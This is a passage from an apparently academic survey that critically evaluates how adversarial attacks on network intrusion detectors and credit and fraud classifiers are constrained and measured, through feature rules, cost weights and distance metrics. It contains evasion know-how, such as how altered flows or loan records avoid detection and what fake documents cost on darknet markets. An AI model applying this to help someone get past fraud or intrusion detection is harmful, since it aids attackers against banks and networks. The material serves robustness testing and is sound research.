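A rule that no training record breaks can still be false. To test for this, Sheatsley and colleagues learned rules from the training data alone and applied them to genuine test records. At least one rule was broken by 401 of those records (1.7%) in NSL-KDD and 14 (0.45%) in the phishing data. These rates are far below the 82% in the main result, so false rules can't explain much of it.

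The few rejected records may still be important. NSL-KDD's test set includes kinds of attack that are missing from its training set, and a new attack is likely to break patterns learned from old ones. According to one learned rule, when connections to a service fail while opening, they are spread across many destinations. Sheatsley and colleagues traced this rule to probe attacks, in which someone searches a network for available services. The rule describes how the attackers in the data behaved, but another attacker could behave differently without breaking any protocol.

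Ben-Tov and colleagues compared rules learned by Valiant's algorithm with denial constraints, which forbid certain combinations of comparisons between two records. Their mining method keeps a denial constraint even if up to 1% of the training records break it. They counted how many of 1,500 genuine bank records each set of rules accepted. They then altered accepted records to break one of the four expert rules, and counted how many of the altered records the learned rules rejected.

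| Rule set | Number of rules | Genuine records accepted | Planted errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valiant's algorithm | 51,000 | 99.1% | 7.9% |
| Denial constraints, small set | 100 | 99.1% | 7.1% |
| Denial constraints, medium set | 5,000 | 88.3% | 75.1% |
| Denial constraints, large set | 3.5 million | 14.4% | 100% |

The medium set has the best balance, but it would label nearly 12% of genuine records "invalid" before any attack was run. A rate of invalid examples based on learned rules is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester also reports the rate for unaltered records. The "planted errors" have a weakness too, because two of the four expert rules behind them are only strong patterns.

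Mined rules can also miss the relations that matter most. Ben-Tov and colleagues took 11 real phishing pages and tried to rebuild them by hand to match the altered feature vectors. Adding the mined rules to the attack gave no improvement over changing fewer features. The rules captured coarse relations, such as a web address having no more digits than characters, but not the subtler ones between different percentages of links on a page.

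Most learned rules need to be discarded before use. NetNomos, built by Hè and colleagues, learned 1,203 rules from CIDDS, and a language model then discarded 1,150 of them as meaningless. Some meaningless rules are harmless because no record could break them, such as the rule from their tests that a flow from source port 80 does not come from source port 433. Rules based on coincidental patterns do more damage because they can exclude genuine traffic. For a NIDS evaluation, the safest approach is probably to take arithmetic rules from the feature extractor and conditional rules from the protocols, and to use learned rules as suggestions for a person to check.

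### Four types of constraint at once

Alhussien and colleagues combined rules about relations between features with the single-value rules from the previous section. They used four types of constraint. The first two limit which features may change and which values each may take. The third, dependency, requires any relation between two features of the original flow to hold in the altered one. The fourth, distribution, requires the mean and standard deviation of each altered feature to stay close to those of the original.

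Their example of a dependency is the average time between packets, which they define as duration divided by the number of packets. For 12 packets over 3 seconds, that gives 0.25 seconds. But 12 packets have only 11 gaps between them, which average 0.273 seconds. The correct rule is the formula that the extractor uses.

Some of their dependencies are regressions, in which a straight line predicts one feature from another. Genuine records scatter around the line, so a record that lies off it contains no contradiction. The distribution constraint can't identify an invalid record either, because it applies to a set of records, and a single record has no standard deviation.

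The constraints greatly reduced the success of white-box attacks against a neural network. On UNSW-NB15, the success rate of Carlini-Wagner fell from 99.30% to 42.20%, and that of DeepFool fell from almost 100% to practically zero. On IoT-23, a dataset of traffic from smart devices, DeepFool fell from 95.15% to 34.36%. These figures count both benign flows mistaken for attacks and attacks mistaken for benign flows. When Alhussien and colleagues counted only attacks mistaken for benign flows, DeepFool's success rate on IoT-23 fell by a similar amount, from 96.38% to 39.20%. The success rate of the black-box attack ZOO against a decision tree hardly changed, but it had less room to fall, since it was only about 20% at best on UNSW-NB15.

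The experiment applied all four types together, so it can't show how much of the drop came from relations between features. The method also adjusts each example to one constraint at a time, and a later adjustment can undo an earlier one. After these adjustments, only 80.88% of the DeepFool examples and 75.85% of the Carlini-Wagner examples were valid, so the 42.20% may include invalid records. A clearer measure would count only examples that fool the model and pass every check.

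### Eight rules for denial-of-service flows

Espindola and colleagues recorded both evasion and rule violations for the same flows. They trained an MLP, a basic neural network, on UNSW-NB15 traffic. It had three hidden layers of 100 units each and 49 input features, 24 for timing and 25 for volume, such as bytes and packet lengths. They tested it on 4,937 records of denial-of-service attacks, which try to overwhelm a service. The network detected 4,788 of them before any alteration, and the success rates below are shares of those 4,788.

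FGSM and PGD could change the timing features, the volume features or both. The perturbation budget ε limited how far each feature could move on a scale from 0 to 1, and ranged from 0.00001 to 0.1. Espindola and colleagues converted the altered values back to their original units and applied eight rules:

- The two columns for total bytes agree, with separate rules for the whole flow, the forward direction and the backward direction.
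- The variance of packet length equals the square of its standard deviation.
- The mean packet length lies between the minimum and the maximum, again with separate rules for the whole flow and each direction.
- If no packets came back, 13 statistics about the backward direction are all 0.

All 4,937 original records passed every rule that applied to them. The results at the largest budget, ε = 0.1, were:

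| Features changed | Attack | Success rate | Detected records with a new violation | Successful evasions with a new violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | FGSM | 61.45% | 2.94% | 58 of 2,942 |
| Timing | PGD | 59.98% | 35.74% | 1,618 of 2,872 |
| Volume | FGSM | 72.41% | 95.38% | 3,422 of 3,467 |
| Volume | PGD | 81.35% | 95.95% | 3,894 of 3,895 |
| Both | FGSM | 60.78% | 95.45% | 2,867 of 2,910 |
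| Both | PGD | 80.85% | 95.59% | 3,865 of 3,871 |

FGSM succeeded about equally often whether it changed timing features alone or both timing and volume features, but the share of records with a new violation was 2.94% with timing alone and 95.45% with both. The success rate therefore doesn't show how many altered records have features that disagree. When PGD changed only volume features, 3,894 of its 3,895 successful evasions broke a rule.

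The 2.94% violation rate for timing-only attacks is low largely because of which rules were chosen. Seven of the eight rules concern bytes or packet lengths, which these attacks don't change. All the violations came from the remaining rule, when an attack gave reply times to a flow that had no replies. None of the rules requires, for example, that the mean gap between packets lie between the smallest and largest gaps. The low rate is therefore weak evidence that timing edits leave a record consistent.

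The high figures for volume also need careful interpretation, because some rules compare duplicate features. Three compare two columns that contain the same byte count, and a fourth compares the variance with its square root, the standard deviation. Almost any attack that edits such columns independently will break these rules. For example, suppose the smallest standard deviation in the data is 0 and a record's scaled standard deviation is s, so its scaled variance is s². Adding 0.1 to both columns gives s + 0.1 and s² + 0.1, and the second is the square of the first only when s = 0.45.

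When two columns should hold the same value, an attacker could repair a mismatch by copying one into the other, though the repaired record might no longer evade the detector. Espindola and colleagues report how many records broke at least one rule, but for the volume attacks they don't give separate counts for each rule, so it is unclear how many violations would remain after this repair. Their figures show that standard attacks don't enforce these relations, but not whether consistent records that evade the detector are hard to find.

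Espindola and colleagues also tested whether statistics for the whole dataset could replace checks on each record. They measured how much the attacks changed the correlations between features (on a scale from −1 to 1). PGD on volume features changed them by only 0.063 on average, although about 96% of the detected records had a new violation. FGSM on timing features changed them by 0.200 but caused very few violations. A set of altered records can therefore keep nearly normal correlations even when almost every record has features that disagree.

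For comparison, Espindola and colleagues altered the timing and length of packets and then extracted the features again. Every resulting record passed the rules. Extracted flows should pass, so this mainly confirms that the rules match the extractor.

The experiment doesn't show that the altered packets evade detection. Changing timestamps can alter how the extractor groups packets into flows, so Espindola and colleagues couldn't match each new record to an old one. They calculated no success rate for this traffic. The sizes of the packet changes aren't on the same scale as ε, and the experiment covers only one model and one category of attack.

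### Impossible records that pass the relation checks

Espindola and colleagues point out that passing every check shows only that the record contains none of the contradictions on the list. Suppose an attack raises the SSH flow's mean packet size to 580 bytes, its total to 6,960 bytes and its rate to 2,320 bytes per second, but leaves the minimum packet size at 40 bytes and the maximum at 600. The total equals 12 × 580, the rate equals 6,960 / 3, and the mean lies between the minimum and the maximum, so every residual is 0.

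However, no set of 12 packets could produce this record. One packet has to be 40 bytes long and the other 11 can be at most 600 bytes each, so the total can't exceed 6,640 bytes. The tester can add a rule for this limit, but only after noticing that it is missing from the list.

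## Weighting features by how hard or conspicuous they are to change

Lists of changeable features and rules about relations between features either allow a change or forbid it, but possible changes usually differ by degree in how hard or conspicuous they are. A loan applicant can misstate both income and the number of pets in the household, but the bank is far more likely to check the income. Someone guessing SSH passwords can easily pad a few packets, while spreading the guesses over a week makes the attack much slower. To account for these differences in a simulated attack, the tester gives each feature a weight, and changing a feature with a higher weight counts more toward the attack's limit on total change.

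Researchers have used feature weights to represent at least three things: how likely an expert is to notice a change, how hard the change is to make, and how much it costs the attacker. These can conflict. Writing a higher income on a loan form is easy but conspicuous, while transferring a car into the applicant's name takes money and paperwork, but a loan officer may never look at car ownership. A result obtained with one kind of weight therefore may not hold for the others.

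### Changes an expert would notice

Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, consider a bank customer who enters false information to get a loan. They assume that an expert checks mainly the features that seem important for the decision, so the attacker should leave those alone and change others. Their attack, LowProFool, looks for a change δ that minimises

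loss(x + δ, t) + λ‖v ⊙ δ‖₂

Here t is the answer the attacker wants, and the loss is low when the model gives that answer. The list v holds a positive weight for each feature, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The second term is the L2 distance after multiplying each change by its weight. If income has a weight of 0.9 and pets a weight of 0.1, moving income by 0.1 adds as much as moving pets by 0.9. A larger λ makes the attack more strictly avoid changing heavily weighted features, but the attack may then fail to fool the model.

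In their experiments, Ballet and colleagues weighted each feature by its absolute correlation with the label rather than involving an expert, so a feature strongly correlated with loan repayment gets a high weight. They chose this measure because it is simple and acknowledge that others are possible. It is a rough substitute for expert judgment, because a loan officer may always check an identity document that does not help predict repayment. The method also barely penalizes changes to a feature whose correlation is near 0, however odd the new value.

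"Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data" compared LowProFool with DeepFool, which doesn't weight features, on four credit datasets. On German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 loan applications, LowProFool succeeded 94% of the time and DeepFool 100%. LowProFool's average change was larger in unweighted distance (0.344 against 0.210) but smaller in weighted distance (0.039 against 0.076). The pattern was the same on the other three datasets. Across all four, LowProFool's success rate was between 3 and 14 percentage points lower than DeepFool's. On three of them, LowProFool's changes were smaller than the typical distance between neighbouring records.

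LowProFool minimises the weighted distance and DeepFool ignores it, so LowProFool's lower weighted distance mainly confirms that the optimisation worked. It is very weak evidence that a loan officer would miss the changes. Ballet and colleagues also treated whole numbers as continuous and dropped categorical features with no natural order, which leaves out many of the entries on a real loan form.

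Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, studied fraud detection, where people do review some of the transactions. They used separate numbers for whether a reviewer checks a feature and how much the model relies on it. Their attack multiplies each change by

αh + β[(1 − h)(1 − v) + hv]

where h is 1 for a checked feature and 0 for an unchecked one, v is the feature's importance to the model, and α and β are constants between 0 and 1. With v on a scale from 0 to 1, a checked feature has a weight of α + β if the model relies on it fully and α if the model ignores it. An unchecked feature has a weight of β if the model ignores it, which discourages pointless changes, and 0 if the model relies on it fully. The attack can then move that last kind of feature any distance for free, so only the limits on its values restrain it.

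Cartella and colleagues tested this on German Credit, treating rejected applications as frauds and assuming that reviewers check 10 of the 20 features. Their model correctly flagged 82 test applications. They used ZOO and two attacks called Boundary and HopSkipJump, which start from a record that already fools the model and gradually move it towards the original. All three attacks succeeded on every application, and they changed the following numbers of checked fields:

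| Attack | Ordinary distance | Weighted distance | Weighted distance, four features fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | 592 | 214 | 228 |
| HopSkipJump | 554 | 465 | 418 |
| ZOO | 159 | 133 | 153 |

The weights reduced the number of checked fields that Boundary changed by 64%, but the reduction for the other two attacks was only 16%. ZOO without weights changed fewer checked fields than Boundary with them, so the choice of attack mattered more than the weighting. To measure the weights' effect, a tester has to compare runs of the same attack with and without them.

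Before Cartella and colleagues adapted the attacks, the success rate was 0% because the attack software stopped as soon as the fraud score fell below 0.5, but their model flagged every application that scored above 0.192. A tester who overlooks such a mismatch could conclude that the model is robust when the attack is just badly configured.

They also submitted 44 altered transactions to a fraud detection system in commercial use. The system gave 35 of them a lower risk score than the originals and automatically accepted six. This shows that examples built on a substitute model can work against a real one. But no reviewer saw those six, so the test doesn't show whether a reviewer would have noticed the changes. Weights based on a reviewer's attention are even harder to justify for a NIDS, where nobody looks at a flow that raises no alert.

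### What a change costs the attacker

Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, argue that being imperceptible is often the wrong requirement. A fraudster who raises a transaction from $200 to $2,000 and still avoids detection has made an obvious change, and a profitable one. They replace the distance limit with a spending limit. The attacker looks for a permitted record x′ that the model misclassifies, subject to

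c(x, x′) = Σ cᵢ(xᵢ, xᵢ′) ≤ ε

where cᵢ is the price of changing feature i from its old value to its new one, and ε is now an amount of money. Raising a feature can cost more than lowering it, and a category can have a price even though it has no meaningful distance. In a second version, the attacker goes ahead only if g(x′) − c(x, x′) ≥ τ, where g is the gain from a successful attack and τ is the smallest acceptable profit. An attacker can then spend more on a valuable transaction than on a small one.

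Other researchers set a separate limit for each feature. In *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019), an expert specifies how far a feature may move from each starting value. For instance, values near either end of the range may be allowed to move less than values near the middle. Kireev and colleagues object that separate limits ignore the total cost, since an attacker who can afford any one of five changes may be unable to afford all five.

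The prices are based on hypothetical scenarios and, for some features, on darknet markets. In a dataset of about 600,000 payments, changing the device type cost $0.10, the email domain $0.20 and the type of payment card $20. For home loans, a new phone number cost $10, a temporary change of car ownership $100 and a fake diploma about $1,000.

The cost of changing a feature need not be proportional to the size of the change. Kireev and colleagues assumed that an applicant could pay $10,000 to share the account of someone with perfect credit, and that each such deal would halve the gap between the applicant's credit score and the maximum of 1. Raising the score from x to x′ then costs 10,000 × log₂((1 − x)/(1 − x′)) dollars. Going from 0.5 to 0.75 costs the same as going from 0.9 to 0.95, although a fixed weight would make the first change five times as expensive.

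A budget is easier to interpret when it is set in money. In the payment data, attacks with a $10 limit succeeded 45.32% of the time, averaged over three types of model. A new card costs $20, so those attacks could change only the device type and the email domain, for at most $0.30 in total. Any limit from $0.30 to just under $20 allows the same changes. The success rate was 56.57% with a $30 limit and 68.20% with no limit. This difference is hard to explain, because all three changes together cost $20.30, which is within the $30 limit.

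The obvious weakness is that a defender has to guess how much it costs an attacker to change each feature. Kireev and colleagues recommend using a lower bound, since a model that withstands an attacker with low costs also withstands one with higher costs. The model can still be vulnerable if the defender underestimates the attacker's budget. When they trained a model to resist attacks costing up to $10, an attacker with $1,000 still made a large profit.

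Prices for individual features are difficult to apply to network flows. Kireev and colleagues avoided features that depend on one another and treated the rest as independent, but most flow features are related. If the SSH attacker waits longer between packets, the duration, the rate and several statistics about gaps all change. Pricing each column separately would count the same delay several times. It would make more sense to measure the action, in hours of delay or number of machines, and then calculate its effect on the columns.

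### How hard the change is

Teuffenbach, Piatkowska and Smith (2020), in *Subverting Network Intrusion Detection*, designed their weights for network traffic. They extended a grouping of flow features by Hashemi, Cusack and Keller, in *Towards Evaluation of NIDSs in Adversarial Setting*, and gave each group a weight:

| Group | Features | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| G0 | Features the attack may not change, such as those of the server's traffic | 0 |
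| G1 | Independent features that no other feature is computed from | 1 |
| G2 | Independent features that other features are computed from | 2 |
| G3 | Features that are hard to change directly, such as statistical summaries and gaps between packets | 3 |

G2 has a higher weight than G1 because changing a G2 feature means recalculating others. G3 has a higher weight still because an attacker has to alter several packets to change a summary such as a standard deviation, and altering the gaps between packets could break the connection. Teuffenbach and colleagues put features computed from others in G0 when they describe the method, but in G3 when they apply it to CICIDS2017. A tester who copies the scheme has to choose one of these groups, because an attack can change features in G3 but not those in G0.

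They added the weights to the Carlini-Wagner attack, which then minimises

‖δ ⊙ w‖₂ + c · g(x + δ ⊙ mask)

while keeping every value of x + δ between 0 and 1. The first term is the weighted distance. In the second, g(x) = log(2 − 2p), where p is the probability that the model assigns to the label the attacker wants, here "benign". This is 0 when p is 0.5 and falls as p approaches 1. A small c gives priority to small changes, and a large c gives priority to fooling the model.

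The mask is a list with a 1 for each feature the attack may change and a 0 for each of the others. It is necessary because a weight of 0, which is supposed to mark a fixed feature, lets the attack change that feature without increasing the distance. For example, moving the server's byte count from 0.1 to 0.9 adds 0.8 × 0 = 0 to the distance, while a change of just 0.1 in a G1 feature adds 0.1. Without a mask, the attack would therefore change the forbidden features first. The mask cancels those changes before they reach the classifier, so the attack gains nothing by making them. The tester should also apply the mask to the final record.

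Teuffenbach and colleagues compared the weighted and original attacks on CICIDS2017, using flows from distributed denial-of-service attacks, in which many machines flood a target. They allowed changes to four features from each of G1, G2 and G3. The success rates were:

| Value of c | Weighted Carlini-Wagner | Original Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50.8% | 55.6% |
| 10 | 87% | 87.7% |

At c = 0.1, the weighted attack hardly changed the G3 features, and its success rate was only 4.8 percentage points lower. At c = 10, the gap was even smaller, but the weights also had less influence on which features changed. The near-tie at 87% therefore doesn't show that an attack can avoid the hard features and still succeed that often. The result at c = 0.1 is better evidence that an attack can succeed while hardly changing them, although nearly half of the attacks failed. The comparison used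 one model, one type of attack and 12 features that Teuffenbach and colleagues chose arbitrarily. They also didn't report how many of the altered flows were valid.

### Feature budgets and perturbation budgets

Teuffenbach and colleagues limited their attacks in two ways. The feature budget is the share of the total weight that belongs to the features an attack may use:

f = (mask · w) / |w|₁

The numerator is the sum of the allowed features' weights, and the denominator is the sum of all the weights. Suppose a dataset has four changeable features in each of G1, G2 and G3. The weights add up to 4 × 1 + 4 × 2 + 4 × 3 = 24. An attack limited to G1 has f = 4/24, or about 0.17. Adding G2 raises f to 12/24, and adding G3 raises it to 1. In the CICIDS2017 comparison, the 12 allowed features also had a total weight of 24, but f was only 0.31 because the denominator included the weights of all 32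 changeable features.

The feature budget counts the features an attack is allowed to change, whether or not it changes them. How far they move is limited separately by the perturbation budget, δ_max, which Teuffenbach and colleagues define as a limit on the average change per allowed feature. Because only the average is limited, a single feature can still change a lot. If 12 features are allowed and δ_max is 0.1, the changes can add up to almost 1.2, so one feature could cross its whole range from 0 to 1 while the others barely change. Allowing more features also raises the permitted total, even if δ_max stays the same.

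Teuffenbach and colleagues set these limits on the same logarithmic scale as the earlier byte-count example, where a change of 0.2 would take the SSH flow from 1,800 bytes to nearly 72,000. Their main result is that changing fewer than 10% of the features, by less than 0.2 on average, can produce attack success rates of up to 100%. Because the scale is logarithmic, these small feature changes can correspond to very large changes in traffic.

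They tried feature budgets from 0.1 to 1 and found that most types of attack succeeded only slightly more often once the feature budget exceeded 0.5. The perturbation budget usually had more influence. However, one detector was an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce normal traffic, which flags records that it reproduces badly. For attacks on it, the number and weight of the allowed features mattered more than the size of the changes, and success required a fairly large budget.

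Teuffenbach and colleagues reported the best result they found for each budget, so these success rates probably overstate what the same attacks would achieve from a random starting point. However, the team attacked only records that the model had classified correctly with at least 80% confidence. This probably lowered the success rates, because it excluded the detected records that were closest to being missed.

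### Combining success and budget in one score

To compare detectors, Teuffenbach and colleagues combined the success rate s and the feature budget f in a vulnerability score, the harmonic mean of s and 1/f. Multiplying the top and bottom of their formula by f gives a simpler version:

vulnerability = 2s / (1 + fs)

A higher score means a more vulnerable detector. The score rises with the success rate and falls with the budget, as it should, but the budget has surprisingly little effect. In the example with 12 features, suppose half of the attacks succeed. The score is 1 / (1 + 0.5 × 4/24), or 0.92, if they need only G1, and 1 / 1.5, or 0.67, if they need all three groups. The budget is six times as large in the second case, but the score is only 28% lower.

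The effect is even weaker when few attacks succeed. At s = 0.1, the score is 0.197 for G1 alone and 0.182 for all three groups. At any fixed success rate, raising the budget from almost zero to full divides the score by 1 + s, which is at most 2. A harmonic mean depends mostly on the smaller of its two numbers, and s is never the larger one here because s is at most 1 and 1/f is at least 1.

The score can therefore rank detectors misleadingly. A detector that misses 35% of attacks restricted to G1 scores 0.66, slightly better than one that misses 50% of unrestricted attacks. Many security teams would consider the first detector worse, because the attacks that beat it are much easier. The score also omits the perturbation budget, so it must be computed separately for each δ_max. A table of success rates for several values of f and δ_max takes more space but avoids these problems.

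### Problems with the numbers 1, 2 and 3

The weights 1, 2 and 3 reflect a judgement that G3 is harder to change than G2, and G2 harder than G1. They don't measure how much harder, but the attack uses them as if they did. Suppose two features affect the model equally and roughly in proportion to the size of the change. Because the L2 distance squares each weighted change, the smallest distance for a given effect on the model comes from moving the feature with weight 3 only one-ninth as far as the one with weight 1.

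Weights of 1, 10 and 100 would give the same ranking, but the G3 feature would move only one ten-thousandth as far as the G1 feature. In the example with 12 features, the feature budget for using G1 alone would also fall from 0.17 to 4/444, or 0.009. Teuffenbach and colleagues recognise that different ratios would strengthen the effect of the weights, but they report results for only one set of weights.

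A more serious problem is that an edit can have a small weighted distance and still make the record contradictory. In the SSH flow, a higher byte total also requires a higher mean packet size. Suppose the total is in G2, the mean is in G3, and each has to move by 0.02 on the scaled axis. Changing only the total gives a weighted distance of 0.04. Changing both gives √(0.04² + 0.06²), or about 0.072. Keeping the record consistent therefore adds 80% to the distance, compared with 41% under equal weights, so the weights push the attack further toward the contradictory record.

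Putting the mean in G0 would be worse, because the attack could then change the total but never correct the mean. It is better to weight only the features that the attacker controls directly and recalculate the dependent features after every step. Even then, the weights can't replace the checks on relations between features, because they make the attack more likely to produce some records than others but don't rule any out.

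### A score based on rules

A tester can also derive the numbers from written rules, which makes them easier for others to check. elShehaby and Matrawy (2024), in *A Novel Perturb-ability Score*, rate how easily an attacker can change a feature by altering traffic, without breaking the connection or defeating the purpose of the attack. A high score means that the feature is easy to change, the reverse of Teuffenbach and colleagues' weights. It is the geometric mean of five numbers, meaning the fifth root of their product:

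| Question | Value |
|---|---|
| Does the feature identify a protocol, address, port, service or connection state? | 0 if so, otherwise 1 |
| How many values can it take? | 0 for one value, 0.5 for two, rising steadily to 1 for 255 or more |
| How many other features correlate strongly with it? | 0.5 + 0.5/2ᵏ for k features |
| Can the attacker reach it? | 1 if directly or through one closely related forward feature, 0.5 if only through several, 0 if not at all |
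| Does changing it require altering the whole flow, as for a mean? | 0.5 if so, otherwise 1 |

For example, suppose the longest gap between forward packets correlates strongly with three other features. Its third number is 0.5625 and the others are 1, so its score is the fifth root of 0.5625, or 0.89. The mean forward packet size has a fifth number of 0.5, so if it also has three correlated features, its score is 0.78. The destination port scores 0 because one of its numbers is 0, which makes the product 0.

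elShehaby and Matrawy call a feature highly perturb-able if it scores at least 0.87, which is roughly the fifth root of 0.5. A feature can therefore have one value of 0.5 and still be in the high class. The low class contains only features that score exactly 0, and everything else is medium. The scale is less gradual than it looks, since no feature can score between 0 and about 0.57. Correlations alone also can't move a feature out of the high class, however many there are.

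They used the score mainly as a defence, by training detectors without the easily changed features. Of the 47 features in UNSW-NB15, 25 scored low, 4 medium and 18 high. Training on only the low-scoring features changed a neural network's F1 score from 0.9557 to 0.9544 and a random forest's from 0.9607 to 0.9585. F1 combines the share of attacks detected with the share of alerts that are correct. Results also hardly changed on a corrected version of CICIDS2018.

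This loss is much smaller than the 7 to 14 percentage points that Li measured after removing every feature an attacker could reach. One possible reason is that elShehaby and Matrawy kept information about destinations, such as an IP address's region and the application that normally uses a port. In a dataset recorded on a test network, such details may reveal which machines the researchers attacked. elShehaby and Matrawy discuss this risk and consider regions safer than raw addresses, but accuracy on the same dataset can't show whether the model relies on these clues.

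They then tested a published attack that pads packets without any knowledge of the detector. Before the defence, it succeeded 22.5% of the time with TCP traffic and 39.4% with UDP traffic against a support vector machine, and 38.4% with UDP against a convolutional network. The other five combinations of model and protocol were already at 0%. Feature selection reduced these three rates to 0%, as expected, since padding can't affect a detector that has no features related to packet size. The result shows that the rules put the right features in the high class for this attack, but it doesn't test an attacker who looks for ways to influence the remaining features.

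Removing features requires retraining, so elShehaby and Matrawy also tried replacing the features' values with typical ones in an already trained detector. This stopped the padding attack too, but the support vector machine's F1 score fell from 0.985 to 0.442 because it had relied on the replaced features. After further adjustments, the score for malicious traffic recovered to 0.82. An attack success rate of 0% is therefore not very useful without the detection rate on unaltered attacks.

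A tester could turn the scores into attack weights, for instance by subtracting each from 1. The tester would still need the mask, because a fixed feature such as the protocol would get a weight of 1, and an attack with enough budget could still change it. The rules also involve judgement. For example, they give every port number a 0, although a client can usually choose its own source port. elShehaby and Matrawy advise practitioners to adjust the thresholds and functions for their own networks.

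Experts disagree about how hard timing features are to change. Teuffenbach and colleagues put the gaps between packets in the group hardest to change, whereas elShehaby and Matrawy give the longest forward gap as an example of a highly perturb-able feature. Both can be right, because delays weaken a flood but make little difference to an attacker who can guess passwords slowly. *Evaluating Deep Learning-based NIDS in Adversarial Settings* compared groups drawn from 76 flow features and concluded that no general decision about the groups holds for every type of attack, because the features depend on one another.

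A tester should therefore set weights separately for each type of attack, ideally by asking several experts to choose them independently. Running the attack with each expert's weights shows whether their disagreement affects the success rate. If one set gives a success rate of 20% and another gives 60%, the tester should report that range.

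## Measuring closeness to real records

Anyone with the same data can measure how far an altered record lies from real ones, whereas experts can disagree about how hard a feature is to change. Testers use this distance because a record very close to genuine traffic probably looks genuine too. The result still depends on several choices by the tester, and a record can be close to real traffic but impossible.

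### Distance to the nearest real record

The tester first chooses a reference set of real records to compare against. If the set contains all the traffic in a dataset, an altered password-guessing flow can pass by being close to benign flows. If it contains only password guessing, the flow has to resemble that attack as the dataset's tools carried it out. Removing records from the set can increase the distance to the nearest one but never reduce it. The tester should exclude the original record, which would otherwise often be the nearest.

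The tester then scales the features, for example by dividing each difference by the feature's range, so that byte counts don't swamp everything else.

Categorical features need separate treatment. With one-hot encoding, changing a category moves two columns by 1 each, which gives an L2 distance of √2, while a numerical feature scaled to between 0 and 1 can contribute at most 1. He and colleagues suggest exploring alternatives such as Gower's distance, which averages one number per feature. For a numerical feature, that number is the difference divided by the feature's range. For a categorical feature, it is 0 if the categories match and 1 if they differ.

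Finally, the tester compares the size of the edit with the gap between the original and its nearest real neighbour. Here is a made-up example for the SSH flow, using four features:

| | Total bytes | Packets | Mean size | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range in the data | 0–100,000 | 0–200 | 0–1,500 | 0–60 s |
| SSH flow | 1,800 | 12 | 150 | 3 s |
| Nearest real flow | 2,100 | 14 | 150 | 3.6 s |
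| Scaled difference | 0.003 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |

The L2 distance between the two real flows is about 0.0145. Raising the SSH flow's total from 1,800 to 2,400 bytes moves that flow by 600 / 100,000, or 0.006, about 41% of that distance. The edit is small by this measure, but a relation check would show that the record is inconsistent, because 12 packets with an unchanged mean of 150 bytes still total 1,800 bytes.

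Correcting the mean to 200 bytes makes the totals agree but increases the distance to 0.034, which is 2.3 times the gap. A tester who rejected every edit larger than the gap would therefore keep the impossible record and discard the consistent one.

### LowProFool's neighbour comparison

Ballet and colleagues used this kind of comparison to judge whether LowProFool's changes to credit records were small. They divided the average change by the average distance from an original record to its closest neighbour. On the Default Credit data, the average weighted change was 5.9% of the average weighted distance. They took this to support their belief that the altered records were imperceptible.

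The same calculation without weights gives a less impressive result. These percentages follow from the averages they published:

| Dataset | Change as a share of the gap, weighted | Unweighted |
|---|---|---|
| Default Credit | 5.9% | 31% |
| Lending Club | 23% | 19% |
| German Credit | 43% | 70% |
| Australian Credit | 382% | 190% |

The 5.9% comes from dividing 0.002 by 0.034, so with rounding the true figure could be from about 4% to 7.5%. The weights have a larger effect. LowProFool puts its changes in features with low weights, whereas real customers differ in all features, including those with high weights. A low weighted ratio is therefore partly due to the attack's design and can't be compared with an unweighted ratio from another study. Testers should report both the weighted and unweighted ratios.

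Ballet and colleagues also apparently looked for neighbours only among the 250 test records. Adding the training records could have revealed closer neighbours and raised all the percentages.

Averages can also hide large edits. On Default Credit, the unweighted change averaged 0.061 with a standard deviation of 0.109, so a few records probably changed much more than the rest. Calculating the ratio for each record and reporting how many exceed 1 would show this. The ratio also allows larger changes to unusual records, because a customer with no close neighbours has a large gap, which keeps the ratio low.

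### Features changed, outliers and narrow spreads

Other measures describe the edit itself. The simplest, often called sparsity, is the number of features changed. A low count suggests a less noticeable edit, but an edit can get a lower count by leaving features that contradict each other. Changing only the SSH flow's total gives a count of one, while also updating the mean and rate to match gives a count of three.

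The Mahalanobis distance allows for correlation. For a change δ, it is

√(δ V⁻¹ δᵀ)

where V is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. Suppose total bytes and mean packet size have a correlation of 0.95. Raising both by one standard deviation gives a distance of 1.01, but raising the total alone gives 3.20. The L2 distance would rank these edits the other way round, at 1.41 and 1.

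To find outliers, a tester usually measures each record's Mahalanobis distance from the average record and compares it with a threshold. If the data follow a normal distribution, the threshold can be taken from a chi-squared table. For two features and a 5% significance level, it is √5.99, or 2.45, so about 5% of genuine records will exceed it. Flow features are rarely close to normal, so the tester should check what percentage of unaltered records actually exceed the threshold.

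The SSH edit would pass easily. If total bytes have a standard deviation of 10,000, an increase of 600 is 0.06 standard deviations, and with the same correlation its Mahalanobis distance is 0.19. Correlation describes a tendency across many records, so the distance can stay small even when a single record contains a small contradiction.

Sensitivity measures changes to features, giving more weight to features that normally vary little. It divides each change by the feature's standard deviation and adds up the results. A change of 0.01 adds 0.05 to the total if the standard deviation is 0.2, but adds 1 if the standard deviation is 0.01. This can expose an odd value in a nearly constant feature, but a rare legitimate value will score just as badly.

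### What these measures show about standard attacks

He and colleagues applied these measures to FGSM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner, DeepFool and LowProFool. They attacked three models, two linear ones and a neural network, on five datasets covering income, credit, reoffending, diabetes and breast cancer. FGSM and PGD could move each feature by at most 0.3. The results for the neural network on the diabetes data, which has eight features, were:

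| Measure | Carlini-Wagner | DeepFool | LowProFool | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 71.88% | 72.66% | 72.66% | 72.66% |
| Features changed | 8.00 | 7.54 | 7.55 | 7.54 |
| L2 distance | 0.211 | 0.291 | 0.602 | 0.794 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.034 | 0.056 | 0.113 | 0.146 |
| Sensitivity | 0.361 | 0.570 | 1.187 | 1.746 |

Carlini-Wagner made the smallest changes by three of the measures, but it changed every feature. It also succeeded less than 30% of the time against one of the linear models on all five datasets.

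LowProFool did worse than its weighted results suggest. In one diabetes record, it raised glucose from 86 to 199 and body mass index from 30.2 to 67.1. DeepFool produced a more obvious error in the reoffending data, where it changed a man's age from 80 to 18 but left his age category at "Greater than 45".

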